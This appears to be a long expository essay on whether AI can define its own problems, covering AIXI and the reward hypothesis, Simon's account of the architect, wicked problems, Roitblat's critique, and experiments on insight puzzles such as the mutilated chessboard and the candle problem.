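Hutter writes that, except in special cases, we know neither an agent's environment nor its utility function (what it should be trying to achieve) in advance, and that AIXI is supposed to solve both problems. It does address the first with its mixture of programs, but for the second, Hutter splits each input to the agent into an observation and a reward, and the reward has to come from outside the agent. He did this deliberately, explaining that people will eventually be the agent's environment and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong."

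So AIXI defines what it would mean to learn driving as well as possible from somebody who rewards good driving, without defining good driving itself. A passenger with a button can serve as the judge, as a listener could in universal search. If she has a fixed standard but won't reveal it, AIXI can work it out from her button presses. AIXI can also learn a standard that changes as she gets used to the car, because the programs in its mixture can make rewards depend on everything that has happened so far.

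But she has to press the button at the right moments. AIXI maximises button presses, which are a proxy for good driving. Researchers have since trained systems to predict such judgements, so that a person doesn't have to make every one. If nobody sends a reward, every policy scores zero and the formula gives no reason to prefer one action to another.

As the critics worded it, their first step required "a test or a reward signal", and it therefore holds for AIXI. Hutter's claim to have defined the objective of AI is right about the general problem of acting on rewards in an unknown world, but it leaves out the part that made driving hard to define. The 2012 overview opens with a remark attributed to Einstein that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it.

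### Can every goal be written as a reward?

Even if somebody is willing to supply rewards, a stream of single numbers may not be able to express what they want. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that it always can, because all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of such a stream. *Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, goes further and proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward.

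A reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), disputes that one number is enough. It quotes Silver and his co-authors as saying that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods that keep objectives separate as solutions for specialised cases.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which Precup and Singh also co-authored, proved that Markov reward, the most common kind, cannot express some quite simple tasks. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a grid should keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In another, there are two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state.

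A two-course dinner has the same structure. The host wants a different wine with each course, in either order, and has to train a robot waiter by assigning a reward to each wine at each course. The rewards for white and red are *W*₁ and *R*₁ with the first course, and *W*₂ and *R*₂ with the second.

- The two acceptable dinners earn *W*₁ + *R*₂ and *R*₁ + *W*₂.
- The two unacceptable dinners earn *W*₁ + *W*₂ and *R*₁ + *R*₂.

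The two acceptable dinners together earn *W*₁ + *R*₁ + *W*₂ + *R*₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of rewards can make both acceptable dinners earn more than both unacceptable ones. Giving the robot a memory solves this. If its state at the second course includes the wine it poured at the first, the host can give a reward of 1 for pouring a different one.

Such tasks are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments, most of which had four states and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward made exactly those policies the best. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike.

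The paper also separates the question of what task Alice has in mind for Bob, a learning agent, from the question of how she can convey it to him. Abel and colleagues suggest treating reward as an answer only to the second question. Their algorithm for designing rewards is fast and correctly reports when no suitable reward exists, but it requires a description of the environment and a list of the policies that Alice finds acceptable. She also needs to know which environment Bob will work in, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

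### The conditions on a goal

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) establishes exactly when the hypothesis is true. It describes a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them, and proves that a Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

1. Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
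2. Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
3. Independence: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal indifference: putting the same experience in front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, and the factor depends only on that experience.

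When the conditions hold, the value of an experience *t* followed by a future *h* is *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × (value of *h*), where *r* is the reward and γ is the factor in the fifth condition. The dinner host violates that condition. She prefers red after white and white after red, but a factor from 0 to 1 can only weaken or erase a preference, not reverse it. If her preferences meet the other four conditions, a reward still exists, though it may depend on the whole history.

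Some of the conditions are demanding. A taxi passenger may want to arrive early but refuse any increase in the risk of a crash to save time. Her preferences break continuity, because no gamble between an early arrival and a crash is exactly as good to her as a safe arrival on time. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of doing as well as possible on one measure while keeping another within a limit can break both independence and continuity. Using several reward numbers instead of one expresses more goals, but only by giving up at least one of the conditions.

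Completeness matters most for ill-defined problems. Being indifferent between two things is different from having no preference between them, and Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that some philosophers consider incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that writing a goal as a reward rules out such cases, and that anyone who does so should be aware of it. The gardener who doesn't yet know whether she cares about shade is in a similar position. She has no view yet on two plans for the garden, which is different from being indifferent between them, so she has no complete set of preferences to turn into a reward.

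When people disagree about the criterion, a majority vote can produce inconsistent preferences even if each person's own preferences are consistent. Suppose three flatmates rank three cleaning rotas as ABC, BCA and CAB. By two votes to one they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the majority's preferences are intransitive. The flatmates could combine their views in another way, but they would have to agree on the method first.

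One could drop the restriction to rewards. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) mentions a generalisation of AIXI in which a goal is any rule that assigns a number to each possible future history. This handles the dinner host example without extra memory, but somebody still has to provide the rule. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, likewise remarks that the user has to define the reward function. It adds that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

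The results on the reward hypothesis establish which goals a designer can express as a reward once she has them, and most well-behaved goals can be expressed this way. They don't show that finding a goal is easy.

### A learner that finds out which inputs matter

Defining a problem requires choosing both a reward and the terms in which to describe the situation. Around 1990, the AI researchers David Chapman and Leslie Kaelbling tried to get a program to choose those terms itself. Chapman (2013), in *Thinking about thinking*, recalls that existing learning methods worked well if the experimenter had already reduced the world to a handful of relevant inputs. With a realistic number of inputs, there were too many combinations for these methods to handle. *Generalization over Input*, a survey of methods for this difficulty, calls it the "structural credit-assignment" problem.

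Chapman and Kaelbling (1991), in *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning*, present a solution called the G algorithm. The learner receives a reward from time to time and doesn't know what earns it. In outline, the method is this:

1. Treat all situations as the same.
2. For each input, compare the rewards that follow when the input is on with those that follow when it is off.
3. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, split the situations in two according to that input.
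4. Repeat the comparison within each part.

Twenty on/off inputs produce about a million possible situations. If only three of the inputs matter, the learner needs to distinguish only eight.

In one test domain, the algorithm reliably found the best policy, but a neural network trained by backpropagation (the standard way of adjusting a network's connections) never did, in runs with many combinations of settings. Chapman and Kaelbling also attributed an earlier success of backpropagation to the task being linear, and so unusually easy.

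This is modest evidence against the critics' fourth step. G reformulated its problem, in the sense that it built its own problem space, using ordinary statistics. The designers still supplied the reward, the actions and the full list of inputs. They also chose to test inputs one at a time, which can miss inputs that matter only in combination. For example, if a reward comes only when exactly one of two lamps is lit, and each lamp is lit at random half the time, neither lamp alone affects the average reward.

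The designers had to formulate a problem themselves. According to Chapman, neither knew much statistics, but once they had phrased their question as whether two samples came from the same distribution, they found Student's *t*-test, a standard way to answer it, after half an hour with a textbook. He believes that finding a good formulation is often most of the work of solving a problem. He says he is biased, because he is unusually good at formulating problems and not especially good at solving them.

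Chapman's later work on drug discovery shows what a learner like G could not have done. A drug works by fitting into a slot in a protein, and in the early 1990s Chapman was on a team that wanted to predict which molecules would fit. Chemists' models described each molecule by which of its atoms were bonded to which, but fit depends mainly on shape, so the models predicted badly. A colleague, Ajay Jain, instead described each molecule by the distances from a set of fixed points to the nearest part of its surface, and the predictions improved dramatically. Given a list of bonds, G could have discarded the irrelevant ones, but it could not have added Jain's distances to the list.

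## Can defining a problem itself be done by search?

Chapman and Kaelbling's learner worked out which inputs mattered, but people had drawn up the list of inputs. Critics expect that whatever a program works out for itself, a person will have defined the problem first. Simon disagreed, and his 1973 paper describes how a program could start from a vague request and define the problem as it went along, using methods that AI researchers already had.

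Herbert Simon pointed out that "ill structured" is a leftover category like "unidentified flying object", because we define both by what is missing. Nobody can prove that such a category is empty, since a single unexplained case leaves the question open. So he examined how an architect designs a house, a job most people would call ill structured, rather than trying to show that programs can solve every ill-structured problem.

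### Simon's architect

Simon started from the General Problem Solver, or GPS, a program he and Newell had helped to write in the late 1950s. GPS compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks in a table for a move that reduces it. If the move isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal. For example, someone who wants to be at the airport notices the distance, thinks of driving, finds that the car has a flat tyre, and sets out to change the tyre. GPS can't begin without a goal or a test, terms for describing states, and a list of moves, and a client who asks for a house supplies almost none of these.

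In Simon's account, the architect fills the gaps a few at a time:

1. The client gives the size of the family and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it.
2. The task reminds the architect of other things to settle early, such as the lot, the general style, the number of storeys and the type of frame. It also brings to mind a rough order of work.
3. The architect divides the house into parts. The house becomes a floor plan and a structure, the structure becomes supports, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities become plumbing, heating and wiring.
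4. On reaching the heating, the architect remembers or looks up what a heating system has to do, which might be to keep the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. Various fuels and ways of distributing the heat come to mind as options.
5. The heating is now a well-defined problem, with a test and a list of options, so GPS could work on it.
6. The answer changes the design, the changed design brings more requirements to mind, and the cycle starts again.

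Simon took the outline from Reitman, whose composer built up a fugue in much the same way.

To redefine a problem while solving it, a program would need a solver, such as GPS, and a large memory. The solver always works on a small, well-defined problem. The memory interrupts it whenever part of the design matches something it has stored, and adds new requirements, subgoals or options to the problem space. Even if everything relevant were collected before starting, an observer would still see a problem that kept changing, because the solver can take in only a few items at once and would have to keep going back for more. Simon called such a problem well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large".

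As a real example, he quoted a 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship, with departments filling the role of the architect's memory. The First Sea Lord and his staff set the speed, range, guns and armour in general terms. Naval constructors drew the approximate shape of the hull, engineers placed the propeller shafts and funnels, and other specialists settled the guns, torpedoes, wiring and boats. About fourteen departments took part, and each had a fairly well-defined job by the time its turn came.

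Simon acknowledged that the architect may solve one part in a way that spoils another, or meet a requirement early on and then forget it. Some requirements may never come to mind. The order of work also affects the result, so an architect who designs the facade before the floor plan ends up with a different kind of house. This last point is a problem for Simon's account. If the house depends on the order in which requirements came to mind, the architect needs some way of telling which order serves the client better, and Simon's process doesn't include one.

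### Is a house like a game of chess?

Simon argued that chess programs already worked like the architect. In his simplified example, a program stores many patterns, each of which suggests a move. It recognises a few of them on the board, looks ahead to evaluate the moves they suggest, and plays one. After the opponent replies, other patterns suggest other moves, so the program works on a slightly different problem every turn, although the rules never change. Simon concluded that well-structured and ill-structured problems may differ only in how much potentially relevant knowledge the solver has. If so, methods that work for chess should extend to designing houses without any new kind of component.

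The comparison between chess and architecture holds for the problem space but not for the success criterion. A chess program may change its proxies, such as the value it puts on an exposed king, but it doesn't have to find out what winning means, because the definition of checkmate is fixed. The architect's criterion grows during the work. Simon would answer that the new requirements are just more information from memory. That is convincing for the heating, because handbooks contain the requirements, but less convincing for whether this family will like living in this house.

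Simon had a little direct evidence too. He and John Hayes had recently built a program that read a problem's instructions in English and turned them into input for a solver like GPS. It handled relatively simple problems, and the person who wrote the instructions had presumably already decided what counted as a solution.

He left perception and language in general outside the scope of the paper. He also conceded that a solver tends to force new information into the formats it already has, which favours existing formulations. This suggests that the solver is better at adding to its picture of a problem than at replacing it.

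### Whether formulation is the real work

Simon remarked that well-structured problems are just ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised. He took this to mean that there was no firm boundary for AI to cross, but a critic can reply that a person has always done the formalising.

In a lecture transcribed in Petersonsphere's *Ep. 27 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis Problem Formulation*, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke makes this complaint bluntly. He says Newell and Simon assumed that all problems were essentially alike, so one strategy would work for all of them and setting up the problem became trivial. His counterexample is taking good notes. Students say they write down the important information, but when asked how they know what is important, they can only offer synonyms such as "relevant" or "crucial". No two students' notes look the same, and it isn't clear what moves would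 produce good ones.

The charge is only partly fair to the Simon of 1973, who wrote that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring problems. He also observed that AI researchers usually studied the idealised problem and left its formulation to informal discussion. But he believed that formulation needs no new kind of mechanism. Vervaeke thinks it depends on what he calls relevance realization, the ability to focus on what matters. Yet he praises Newell and Simon for refusing to explain the mind by putting a little man inside the head, who would need another little man inside his own. By that standard, his lecture only names the ability that needs explaining.

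His best example is a puzzle about a chessboard, which has 64 squares and can be covered exactly by 32 dominoes. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? People who try out arrangements face far too many to check. But a domino always covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so no arrangement can work because the board has more squares of one colour than of the other.

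Newell and Simon replied to the critics that if formulation were everything, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be a problem. They are clearly right about chess, where your hundredth game can be as hard as your first. But in the domino puzzle, once you have noticed the colours, you can solve the puzzle for a larger board immediately, as you would expect if finding the right formulation had been nearly all the work. So their reply refutes the claim that formulation is always all of the work, but it doesn't show how much of the work it usually is.

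The data scientist Herbert Roitblat, in *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, adapted from his 2020 book, distinguishes path problems from insight problems. In a path problem, the solver is given a starting state, a goal and a set of moves, and can usually tell whether a move brings the goal closer. In an insight problem, the solver must first find a suitable representation of the problem, and often can't detect any progress until it is nearly solved. One example asks how many socks you must take from a drawer to be certain of a matching pair, if it contains five black socks for every four brown ones. Many educated people start calculating with the ratio, but the answer is three whatever the ratio, because there are only two colours.

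Simon eventually proposed a separate kind of search for such problems. In 1990, he and Craig Kaplan compared them to looking for a diamond in a huge dark room. After groping about for a while, you might decide to look for the light switch instead, which is still a search, but in a different space. Roitblat (2025) quotes the comparison in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* and replies that a program can grope along the floor or look for the switch, but can't change from one to the other unless its designers built in both.

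### Bonds, cubes and distances

Chapman wrote *Thinking about thinking* after discussions about whether Bayesian probability is the main tool of good thinking, and much of it is about the work people have to do before they can use a formal method. To apply Bayesian statistics, you list some hypotheses, decide what would count as evidence, and then calculate how the evidence should change your confidence in each hypothesis. Chapman calls the calculation trivial, but listing the hypotheses is difficult. If you want to know what causes manic depression, there is a logically possible hypothesis for every grain of sand in the universe, namely that this grain is the sole cause. You can't test them all, and you ignore them without considering them.

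AIXI has an answer to this in principle, though no computer can run it. It would give each of these hypotheses a tiny weight, because it takes a long program to pick out one particular grain of sand.

According to Chapman, a vocabulary for describing a problem has to make the distinctions that the solution will need and leave out enough detail to keep the problem manageable. "Sadness" is probably too coarse a term for explaining manic depression, because it lumps together several different things, while the voltage of every neuron in the brain is far too fine a description.

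His main example is his drug-discovery team's attempt to predict which molecules would fit a protein. The chemists' lists of bonds failed the first requirement because they didn't capture the differences in shape that decide whether a molecule fits. Everybody in the field knew that shape mattered, but it was difficult to write down.

An academic group had tried dividing space into small cubes and recording whether each one was inside the molecule. Their predictions were barely better than those based on bonds, because this description failed the second requirement. A grid with 10 cubes along each edge has 1,000 cubes, and halving their width raises that to 8,000. With so many numbers per molecule and a limited set of tested molecules, a statistical method will find patterns that are only coincidences. Most of the cubes are also uninformative because they are deep inside the molecule or nowhere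 near it. Jain's distances from fixed points to the surface needed fewer numbers, and each described the surface.

You can't be sure which distinctions a solution needs until you have the solution. Chapman therefore recommends going back and forth between formulating the problem and trying to solve it, using each attempt at a solution to improve the formulation. This requires recognising partial progress in both, which he thinks formal methods can rarely measure.

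Chapman's own early research is an example. He had studied how a robot should plan. To stack a red block on a green one and the green one on a blue one, for instance, it must move the green block first. He found a method that always worked, but he also proved that the general problem was NP-complete, which means that no method is fast on every case unless P equals NP. Yet people get things done all day, so Chapman and a colleague, Phil Agre, concluded that the formulation was wrong. They spent a couple of years observing people doing ordinary activities. Someone scrambling eggs doesn't need a complete plan, because they can look at the eggs in the pan and see what to do next.

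Simon's architect also goes back and forth, but the two accounts differ on where new terms come from. The architect's terms come from memory, but the chemists' memories supplied bonds, which were the wrong terms. This is the conservatism that Simon had warned about. Once Jain had suggested distances, however, a computer could have compared the three descriptions by how well they predicted the fit of molecules that chemists had already tested. This is only one case, and Chapman was describing a project he had worked on some twenty years earlier.

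### Wicked problems

The dominoes, the socks and the drug molecules all have fixed tests, even if the right terms are hard to find. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called problems without fixed tests "wicked" and contrasted them with the "tame" problems of science and engineering. They first presented the paper in December 1969 and published it in the same year as Simon's.

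Residents of a city with too much traffic may disagree about the cause. One blames narrow roads, another blames cheap parking, and a third blames the distance between homes and jobs. Each explanation implies a different remedy, so a planner who chooses an explanation has largely chosen a policy. Simon's architect can cross out a bad staircase, but Rittel and Webber's planners can't try out a new motorway and then take it back, because every attempt affects people's lives.

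Rittel and Webber also held that every wicked problem is essentially unique. If so, Newell and Simon's argument about a series of similar tasks doesn't apply to planning, because planning problems don't form such a series. A planner who has dealt with traffic in one city may still have to start again in the next.

Rittel and Webber's most serious objection concerns the criterion for judging a solution. They wrote that a society with many different values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so a social policy cannot meaningfully be called correct or optimal without severe qualifications. Even a planner with a perfect memory and unlimited computing power would lack an undisputed criterion. The navy's departments also wanted incompatible things, but they settled their differences in conference and submitted the design to a Board with authority to approve it,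 whereas people in a city may also dispute the authority of whoever decides.

Later research suggests that the distinction between wicked and tame problems is too sharp. *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* surveyed policy experts, who saw few if any policy problems as having all the features of wickedness. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017) examined climate change, genetically modified food and fracking, and concluded that any policy problem can show wicked tendencies, however much scientific information is available. More information alone is therefore unlikely to resolve them.

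*Problematizing ‘wickedness’* (2018) describes policy work in a way that resembles Simon's account of the architect. Practitioners break a problem into smaller questions, close some and reopen others, and act on partial answers. But they also have to negotiate with opponents as they go, and nothing in Simon's memory-and-solver design corresponds to that.

### Anthropogenic debt

Roitblat extends the critics' case to current AI, which he says carries an "anthropogenic debt" to the people who structured its problems. He lists seventeen human contributions to a language model, including the training data, the types of layer, the training task, the measures of progress and the prompt. He lists one contribution by the machine, adjusting the parameters. He compares giving the model the credit to praising a marathon runner who drove to within a few feet of the finish and walked across. Similarly,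 anyone who passed high-school algebra can put numbers into *E* = *mc*², but Einstein had to see that mass and energy were related.

One of Roitblat's cases is a medical trial that compared a language model working alone with doctors, some of whom could use the same model. The researchers had spent significant time refining the prompt for the model working alone, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the trial measured the quality of the prompts.

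Researchers have handed several items on the list to machines, which makes it a weaker objection. *Problem Learning* (Zhang, 2021) describes programs that design network architectures, loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) and optimisation methods. People also rely on things they didn't create. An architect, for example, didn't invent the need for warmth, arithmetic or the idea of a floor plan.

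Roitblat also wrote that models could not solve an insight problem with no known answer. If correct, the proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026 are evidence against that claim, though mathematicians had formulated the conjecture decades earlier.

Zhang wants to automate problem definition as well. He describes a space of problems that a program could explore by learning from its failures, generalising problems it already has, or combining them. The program would look for problems that are "valid and ethical". It might exclude predicting somebody's sexual orientation, for example, but allow predicting life expectancy if it handled the task with great care. Zhang adds that the machine must also learn how to evaluate its solutions. But the program would need a way to tell which problems are valid and ethical, so the critics' original complaint also applies to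 the search for problems.

### The regress

A search needs a criterion, so to define a problem by search, you would need a criterion for good definitions. If you also searched for that criterion, you would need a criterion for good criteria, and so on. At some point you have to use a criterion that you didn't find by searching.

No such regress arises if the test is fixed and only the terms are wrong. You can judge a formulation of the domino puzzle by whether it leads to a valid proof, and a program can check the proof. Levin's universal search would find the colours by itself, because one of the programs it tries colours the board and counts squares. But suppose the solver takes 20 bits to write when somebody has already mentioned colours, and 50 bits when nobody has. On the assumptions of the earlier table, not having the hint lengthens the search from 37 minutes to 75,000 years. So insight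 problems show that reformulation can take a blind search a very long time, but not that it is impossible.

When the criterion itself is missing, the regress argument correctly shows that some criterion must come from outside the search. It doesn't show that a person has to supply a new one for every problem, as the strong conclusion requires, since one criterion might work for thousands of problems. The argument also applies to people, who do define problems. Either something stops the regress for them, in which case it might do the same for a machine, or they define problems in some way other than search.

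Simon's architect uses both search and memory to define the problem. The task brings to mind a figure of 70°F from a handbook, so the architect doesn't search through all possible temperatures. Simon's answer is therefore closer to saying that search and memory together can define a problem. Memory handles the part that the regress argument is about, as long as it contains something suitable.

### Where the regress can stop

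A search for a problem's definition could stop at the formulation that makes the problem easiest to solve. This rule fails by itself, because the easiest version of "write a good jazz tune" is "write a tune". Roitblat describes a real case involving Bongard problems, in which the solver sees two groups of six drawings and has to say what feature the first group has and the second lacks. In 2018 a developer, Kharagorgiev, got a neural network to perform passably after changing the task to choosing which of two pictures belonged with a group. The new task was easier partly because the network no longer had to come up with the feature. Ease can help to choose a problem space if there is a separate check that the solution still solves the original problem. It can't supply a missing criterion of any of the four kinds, whether recognisable, hidden, open or disputed.

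Prediction is more useful. Roitblat asks what comes next after 8, 5, 4, 9. Many rules fit these four digits, but if the next three are 1, 7 and 6, hardly any simple rule fits except alphabetical order in English: eight, five, four, nine, one, seven, six. Similarly, a learner can uncover a hidden criterion by predicting a friend's reactions to presents, or imitate a recognisable one by predicting which soups a cook will send back.

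Prediction works less well when the criterion for a good solution is unsettled. If a gardener would learn to love shade in one garden and sunlight in another, you could predict both correctly and still not know which garden to plant. When people disagree, a good predictor can forecast each person's opinion, but that doesn't settle whose should count. Somebody also has to choose what to predict. Predicting only how well a molecule fits a protein, for example, could miss that the molecule is poisonous.

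Most architects would probably rely on the client's reaction. This suits a recognisable criterion, because the client only has to look at a drawing and say what is wrong with it. It also reveals a hidden criterion if she is willing to react honestly, and it can handle an open one, because she can make up her mind while looking at the drawings. But it is slow, and her reaction to a drawing is only a proxy for her reaction to the house. Simon observed that even models fall well short of predicting what a building will be like. On his account, the more distinguished the architect, the less the client should expect to set the requirements. In such cases, many of them come from the architect's taste.

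The last stopping point is the preferences a solver already has, such as taste. People are born with some preferences and acquire others, and they can act on them without justifying them first. The gardener can find out that she wants shade because sitting in the sun makes her uncomfortable. She didn't use another criterion to choose that reaction. Evolution produced it without anybody deciding what evolution was for. Preferences like these can therefore settle an open criterion, and they also let a person apply a recognisable one, but they provide only a first guess at someone else's hidden criterion.

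A machine could also have built-in or learned preferences, which would stop the regress in the same way. Roitblat would say, correctly, that these came from its designers or from human data, but the gardener's preferences came from her ancestors and her upbringing. It matters more to the person with the problem whether the machine's preferences are close enough to her own. If they aren't, the machine may successfully define and solve a problem that isn't hers.

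None of these four stopping points settles a disputed criterion. Two owners of one house can each have firm preferences and react to the drawings, but disagree with each other on both. They need a procedure, such as taking turns, bargaining, or letting whoever is paying decide. A program could propose procedures and predict how each would turn out, but the owners would still have to accept one.

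## Experiments on how people represent and define problems

Simon and his critics disagreed about how much of problem solving is formulating the problem. Psychologists can test the part of this question that concerns people by giving them the same problem in different forms, or by making them restate a problem before they start on it.

### The mutilated chessboard

The philosopher Max Black posed the domino puzzle, now usually called the mutilated chessboard, in 1946. The colour proof uses the fact that each domino covers one square of each colour. Thirty-one dominoes would therefore cover 31 black squares and 31 white ones, but if the missing corners are white, 32 black squares and 30 white ones remain.

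Someone who hasn't thought of the colours can only try arrangements. The number of ways to cover an intact board gives a rough idea of how many there are to rule out:

| Board | Ways to cover the intact board | Squares of each colour without the corners |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 36 | 8 and 6 |
| 6 × 6 | 6,728 | 18 and 16 |
| 8 × 8 | 12,988,816 | 32 and 30 |
| 10 × 10 | 258,584,046,368 | 50 and 48 |

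The colour proof is equally short for all of them.

Computers have the same trouble. On the 8 × 8 board without its corners, there are 108 places where a domino could go, so a program can describe any arrangement with 108 yes-or-no choices. Exactly one domino must cover each square. Many solvers reason from such rules by resolution, which combines two statements at a time to get a third. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) explains that the length of any resolution proof for this puzzle grows exponentially with the size of the board. The solver in *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) also slowed down exponentially when it used its most straightforward methods. It did much better when it worked across the board one column at a time, although the problem statement stayed the same.

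*Apply All, Prove Once* shortens proofs by letting the solver introduce new terms for counting. The arithmetic follows the colour proof. It adds up the rule "exactly one domino covers this square" for all the black squares and subtracts the same rule for all the white squares. Each possible domino is added once and subtracted once, so the dominoes cancel and leave 0 = 32 − 30, which is false. The solver needs only the remainders after division by 3, which keeps the numbers small. With reusable lemmas as well, proofs stay under a million clauses for boards up to 318 × 318.

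People thought of that reformulation, but a machine can sometimes find a useful one. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes an automated way to produce solvers that each specialise in one family of problems. The standard solver solved two of five mutilated chessboards, while the best specialised solver solved all five and was about 13,000 times faster, even counting the time to verify its proofs. Another specialised solver, which looked for a different kind of structure, solved only one. This is evidence for Simon's side, though in a setting where a program can check every answer and time every attempt.

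Even writing down the human proof for a computer depends on the choice of terms. *The Mutilated Checkerboard in Set Theory* (McCarthy, 2001) describes the board as pairs of numbers from (0, 0) to (7, 7). Its definitions don't mention colours, but a square's colour depends on whether the sum of its two numbers is even or odd. McCarthy knew of no system that would accept his description and his short proof. Paulson (1996) had already used the proof-checking program Isabelle to verify a proof, with definitions he chose to suit it. He called the exercise "an object lesson in choosing a good formalization".

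### Bread and butter

Kaplan and Simon gave the puzzle to people and published the results in *In Search of Insight* (1990). The puzzle is very hard to solve without help. One graduate student in chemical engineering worked on it for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it.

The experimenters used four versions of the board: a blank grid, one with the usual colours, one with the words "black" and "pink" in alternate squares, and one with "bread" and "butter" instead. They gave hints to people who got stuck. People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as people with the blank one, and needed one hint on average instead of about three. The other two groups came in between. Colours are easy to ignore because a chessboard always has them. The words "bread" and "butter" are harder to ignore because they are unexpected there, and they also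 name things that come as a pair.

Kaplan and Simon concluded that people who get nowhere by trying different arrangements of dominoes start searching for another way to describe the problem. This second search could also go on forever, so something has to narrow it. Noticing what stays constant helps. For example, whenever you place 30 dominoes, the two squares left over have the same colour and are never next to each other. Asking why brings you close to the proof.

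*Insight into the ten-penny problem* calls this the "nothing special" view of insight, because it explains insight by the same processes as any other problem solving. *What makes an insight problem?* says that theories of this type had made little progress in explaining insight, with the exception of Kaplan and Simon's work.

But the experimenters already knew the proof when they chose the labels, which isn't possible for a problem that nobody has solved. Looking for constants is more useful to a solver who starts from nothing. Many things stay constant between attempts, though, including the size of the dominoes and the shape of the board, so the solver still has to guess which of them matters.

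Knowledge can help with the guess. In *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019), chess experts did better than other people on the mutilated chessboard but had less of an "Aha!" experience. They had no such advantage on a puzzle about eight coins, so they weren't simply better at insight. They already knew the colour pattern, as Simon's account of the architect's memory would predict.

### A box of tacks

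The psychologist Karl Duncker asked people to fix a candle to a wall, using matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. In *AHA!*, Kaplan (1988) tabulates the results of this experiment and a later one, in which Sam Glucksberg and Robert Weisberg showed people a picture of the objects with different labels.

| What people saw | Solved the problem | Used the box in their first solution |
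|---|---|---|
| Tacks outside the box (Duncker) | 100% | not reported |
| Tacks in the box (Duncker) | 42.9% | not reported |
| Every object labelled, including the box | 100% | 95% |
| No labels | 85% | 65% |
| Only the tacks labelled | 77.1% | 54.3% |

Duncker's sample may have been tiny, since 42.9% is three people out of seven. The later experiment showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Compared with people who saw no labels, more people thought of using the box when every object in the picture was labeled, including the box, and fewer did when only the tacks were labeled.

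Kaplan built a small neural network, also called AHA!, that reproduces this pattern. It produces one idea at a time, such as "attach the candle with tacks", and a rejected idea becomes less active. It reached a partial solution on its fourth idea when the input made the box and the tacks separately noticeable, and on its tenth when the input treated them as one thing. When only the tacks stood out, it got stuck after eleven ideas. Kaplan set the strengths of these inputs to match the experiments, so the fit shows that such a mechanism could work but isn't much of a test. He also listed every possible idea in advance and rejected the bad ones himself. Like Chapman and Kaelbling's learner, the network could shift its attention between terms but couldn't add new ones.

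*Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* tried to separate the difficulty of finding the right terms for a problem from the difficulty of the search that follows. Its 168 participants worked on a puzzle in which you turn five squares into four by moving a few sticks. One hint narrowed the initial search, and another encouraged people to see the figure differently. Either hint alone had little effect, but the two together raised the solution rate significantly. This suggests that formulating the problem is more than a trivial part of the work, but not all of it.

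Durso, Rea and Dayton, in *Graph-Theoretic Confirmation of Restructuring During Insight*, looked for direct evidence that people's representation of a problem changes when they solve it. They used a riddle in which a man asks a bartender for water, the bartender points a gun at him, and the man says thank you and leaves. The answer is that the man had hiccups. Participants then rated how closely pairs of concepts were related, and the researchers turned the ratings into one network for people who had solved the riddle and another for those who hadn't. The two groups connected the concepts differently. Since participants gave these ratings at the end, the new connections could be a result of knowing the answer, so they don't show how anyone found it.

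### Monsters and globes

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. Simon and his colleagues wrote other puzzles with exactly the same structure. In one, three monsters of different sizes hold three globes of different sizes and have to change the sizes of their globes.

| Tower of Hanoi | Monster puzzle |
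|---|---|
| Disk | Monster (the smallest disk is the largest monster) |
| Peg | Size of the globe that the monster holds |
| Move a disk to another peg | Change a globe to another size |
| Only the top disk on a peg can move | If several globes are the same size, only the largest monster holding one can change it |
| A disk can't go on a smaller disk | A monster can't give its globe the same size as a larger monster's |

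The three-disk, three-peg Tower of Hanoi and the monster puzzle each have 27 positions, and every move in one corresponds to a move in the other. This is a perfect reduction, so a program with a table of these correspondences could solve the monster puzzle as easily as the Tower of Hanoi.

People find the monster versions of the puzzle much harder. In the 1970s, John Hayes and Simon found that people took about twice as long to solve a version where the monsters change the sizes of the globes as one where they pass the globes to each other. In *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (1985), Kenneth Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon compared more versions and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the one with ordinary disks and pegs.

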